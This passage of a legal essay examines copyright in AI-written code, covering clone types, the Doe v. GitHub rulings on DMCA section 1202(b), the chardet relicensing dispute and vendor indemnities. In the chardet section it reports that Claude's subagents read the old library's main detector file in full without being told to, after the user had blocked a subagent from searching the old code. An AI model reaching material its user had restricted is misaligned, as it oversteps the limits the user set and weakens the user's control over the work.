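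Suppose instead that the function is one small part of a program of several thousand lines, whose author made many choices that neither efficiency nor convention required. Someone copies the whole program and replaces every name, as in the Type 2 version. The copy still has all the author's statements in the same order, divided into the same functions, which call each other in the same way. Only the names have changed, so the copy can still be substantially similar to the original. If anything, systematic renaming might persuade a judge that the defendant knew about the copying and wanted to hide it.

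The Type 4 version behaves the same as the original, but that isn't enough to establish infringement. Many programmers could have written it independently, and even one who had seen the original would have taken mainly its purpose, which copyright doesn't protect.

This limits how much of the functional memorisation that Meeus and colleagues found is a copyright problem. For the Bulgarian commission function, the model mostly reproduced business rules. A company would usually rely on trade secret law to stop others from using such rules, but that law doesn't help once the company has published them.

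The clone types therefore do not correspond to legal categories. An exact copy of eight conventional lines may be lawful, while a translation of a whole program into another language may infringe even though it shares hardly any text with the original. Verbatim filters also skip the filtration step, which excludes unprotected elements before the comparison, so they flag stock code that copyright doesn't protect. They also miss protected code whose identifiers have been renamed.

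### Doe v. GitHub

The main US lawsuit over copied code in Copilot has not tested any of this. In *Doe v. GitHub*, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over code they had published on GitHub under open-source licences. EFF (2025), a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, points out that the programmers did not claim that the generated code infringed their copyright. They relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing or altering copyright management information, such as the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms.

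The claim suited the programmers because they objected to missing notices and the section does not mention substantial similarity. But the district court read into the section a requirement that copies be identical to the original. According to Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, the court ruled in January 2024 that Copilot's snippets did not meet this requirement, so there was no violation. Even near-identical copies were not enough, according to the programmers' *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025).

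Under that rule, changing a single name could have defeated the claim. The legal test would have been about as easy to evade as a verbatim filter, and a model that altered everything it copied would never have violated the section.

The programmers then amended their complaint to allege that a user who left Copilot's duplicate detection filter off could receive an identical match of 150 characters and use it without attribution, according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*. Judge Jon Tigar replied that they had shown only that this was possible, not why it was plausible. He dismissed the DMCA claim for good but let the breach of contract claim proceed.

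In September 2024, the district judge allowed an immediate appeal on whether section 1202(b) requires an identical copy. Sinatra (2024), in *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, describes this as one of the first AI questions that a district court had sent for immediate appeal. By the time of the appeal, the two sides no longer disagreed on that question, and the *Reply Brief* quotes the companies' own briefs as accepting that a copy need not be completely identical. The companies argued instead that differences strongly suggest that nobody removed anything from the original.

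The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* on September 16, 2026. Judge Eric Miller (2026) wrote for a panel of three that the programmers' own allegations showed that Copilot does not remove copyright information from existing works but creates "new works that never contained that information". The panel did accept that the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, so they had the right to bring the claim.

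The panel appears not to have addressed the district court's identical-copy rule. It based its decision on the finding that nobody had removed anything, which is a separate question from how closely the output matched. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) reports that the court said similarity between two works can still be circumstantial evidence of removal, which would make little sense if only identical copies counted. CCIA, a technology trade association, filed a brief supporting the companies, so it had no obvious motive to emphasize a point that helps future plaintiffs.

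In one respect, the decision is worse for the programmers than a strict identical-copy rule, under which they could have won by finding an exact copy. Their complaint already included examples they called "essentially verbatim", but the claim still failed because the panel regarded Copilot's output as newly created. A closer match alone would probably not have helped them. They would have needed facts showing that the companies removed the notice from an existing copy.

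The programmers did have such a theory, that the companies stripped the notices from the code while preparing it for training. The panel refused to consider this "input" theory because the programmers had forfeited it, but another plaintiff could still raise it.

Two claims for breach of contract remain, and neither was part of the appeal. Any programmer who can prove substantial similarity can also still bring an ordinary infringement claim over an altered copy. The ruling means only that leaving out the author's name does not by itself violate section 1202(b).

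### The chardet dispute

A different dispute, which began in March 2026, bears more directly on when an altered copy still counts as a copy. It concerns Chardet, a Python library that detects which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim wrote it in 2006 by porting code from Mozilla, and released it under the LGPL, a copyleft licence. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained it since 2012, says it is downloaded more than 130 million times a month. The licence had kept it out of Python's standard library.

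Blanchard had Anthropic's Claude write a new version from scratch in five days, a job he estimates would have taken him months without it. He released it as chardet 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence, keeping the same name and public interface. Pilgrim objected within days. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*, reprints Pilgrim's complaint that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. Pilgrim called the claim of a complete rewrite irrelevant because the maintainers had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code".

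Pilgrim was comparing the rewrite with a clean-room implementation, in which one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original writes the new program. Altai used a version of this method for its rewrite. Blanchard conceded that he had no such separation, but argued that its purpose is to produce independent code and that he could show that his code was independent by measuring the result.

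He ran JPlag, which compares the structure of programs without their names, on a series of chardet releases. These are some of the scores:

| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

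The 0.04% average is much less impressive than it looks because JPlag divides the matching code in both programs by their combined length. Version 6.0.0 has about 293,000 lines, most of them generated tables, while 7.0.0 has about 4,000. Even if every line of 7.0.0 had come straight from 6.0.0, the average would be only about 2.7%, assuming similar numbers of tokens per line. The same problem affects the comparison of 5.2.0 with 6.0.0, which averages 3.3% although Blanchard says the detection code carried over unchanged.

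The maximum is the better measure, because it appears to be the matching share of the shorter program. For 7.0.0 it is 1.3%, or 47 tokens in three matches, none of which looks like copying. One pairs two unrelated lists of imports, another pairs routine code that sets up a command-line tool, and the third pairs a list of language codes with a series of variables set to `False`.

Blanchard also used Copydetect, which relies on winnowing, as Moss does. The closest match between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, at 59%, was a three-line file that starts the program. A more interesting match, of about 10%, was between the two main detector files. Both contained a way of counting null bytes and a table of equivalent encodings. Blanchard attributes these similarities to the nature of the problem and to published standards.

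### What Claude had seen

Claude clearly had access to the old code, although the similarity scores don't show whether it did. Blanchard says chardet's source is in Claude's training data. When he asked Claude to describe the old design from memory, it explained in detail how the parts worked, though it got some wrong and made up names for values that are unnamed in the source.

Claude also read some of the old code during the project. Blanchard first said he had started in an empty repository "with no access to the old source tree", but he published a fuller account after going through the session logs. He had told Claude to use several files that he says were almost entirely his own work. On the first day, he had blocked one of Claude's subagents (helper processes that it starts for parts of a task) from searching the old code. Two days later, subagents read the old version's main detector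 file in full without being told to.

By then Claude had already written the new detection engine, so that file can't have shaped the engine's first version. Blanchard adds that he wrote 510 of the file's 567 lines, according to Git, the tool that records changes to the code. But Git attributes each line to whoever last changed it, and a programmer can rewrite every line of a file while keeping someone else's design. His finding that Git attributes no line of 7.0.0 to Pilgrim is therefore weak evidence of independence.

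Pilgrim therefore has a strong argument about access, but access alone does not make a program a derivative work. US law does not require a clean room, though one is useful as evidence that any similarities are coincidental. It matters less if there are few similarities.

Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current version of the LGPL, took this view later in March in a comment that Willison quotes. He saw no basis for concluding that 7.0.0 had to be under the LGPL, because as far as he knew nobody had identified protected material from earlier versions in it. He added that he probably would not have chosen the MIT licence himself. In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker, a specialist in open-source licensing, thinks Fontana is probably right about copyright. She sees the reuse of the name as a separate issue of trademarks and other developers' expectations.

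Blanchard later replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which doesn't require a copyright notice. This avoids the question of whether anyone can own the copyright in AI-written code. It doesn't answer Pilgrim's objection, because if 7.0.0 is a derivative of the old code, Blanchard could not release it under 0BSD either.

### What a low similarity score can prove

JPlag's similarity score of 1.3% is good evidence that chardet 7.0.0 contains no large block of the old code with only the names or layout changed. The score is also in the range that Sağlam and Schmid found for unrelated student programs, and well below their medians for programs that GPT-4 had rewritten.

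A low similarity score is weak evidence that a rewrite owes nothing to the original. A little refactoring can reduce a JPlag score to zero, and the detectors tested in Launder-Bench did poorly on repositories that AI agents had rewritten. In *The relicensing of chardet*, Corbet (2026) gives the example of a translation into Lisp, which would score very low even though most people would agree that it was derived from the original.

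In Blanchard's own table, chardet 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 have a maximum similarity of only 44%, though nobody disputes that 3.0.0 developed out of 2.3.0. If ordinary maintenance can lower the score that far, a deliberate rewrite could presumably lower it much further while keeping a good deal of the original design.

A score for a whole program can also hide a small copied part. A copied 40-line function would add only about one percentage point to the score of a 4,000-line program. Blanchard deals with this by publishing every match that JPlag found. These matches are more informative than the percentages, but they still leave out any similarity that JPlag can't detect.

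Comparing the designs is more useful, and Blanchard has a reasonable case there. The old version runs dozens of detectors in parallel, each with its own running score. The new one passes the text through 12 stages in sequence, narrowing down the possible encodings as it goes. Blanchard argues that the remaining similarities also appear in detectors from Google and Firefox, and therefore come from the problem rather than from Pilgrim's code. This is a filtration argument under the Altai test, which he applies explicitly. However, he is defending his own release, and no court has checked his analysis.

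Behaviour tests would be little help in this dispute. Version 7.0.0 is supposed to replace the old one without breaking anyone's program, so it has to give the same answers most of the time, whether or not its code was copied. It would be more informative to run a control, giving the same specification to a comparable model that was not trained on chardet and checking whether its design was as close to the old one. This would be expensive, and it might be impossible to find a capable model that was not trained on such a popular library.

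In court, Pilgrim would bear the burden of proof. He would have to identify particular protected choices that survived from his code, which Fontana says nobody has done, but he would not have to explain away the low score. A low score makes such choices harder to find but doesn't prove that there are none. An owner of less well-known code might never learn that there was anything to look for.

### Copyright indemnities

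Many companies that use code models rely on an indemnity instead of trying to settle such questions themselves. An indemnity is a vendor's promise to defend a customer against a copyright claim and pay the resulting costs. In September 2023, Microsoft promised this to commercial customers of its Copilot products, provided they used the products' guardrails and content filters.

Vendors revise these terms, so a customer has to check each product's current contract to see whether labelling matches is enough or the customer has to block them. The customer also has to check how any such condition applies to Copilot's background agent and command-line tool, which can output matching code even when the customer has chosen Block.

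A condition of this kind concerns the customer's settings, not whether the output is a copy. An altered copy that passes the filter could still infringe, but the vendor would have to deal with the claim if the customer had met the conditions and no other exclusion applied. That may be the filter's greatest benefit to a company with such a contract, but it doesn't help the programmer whose code the model copied.
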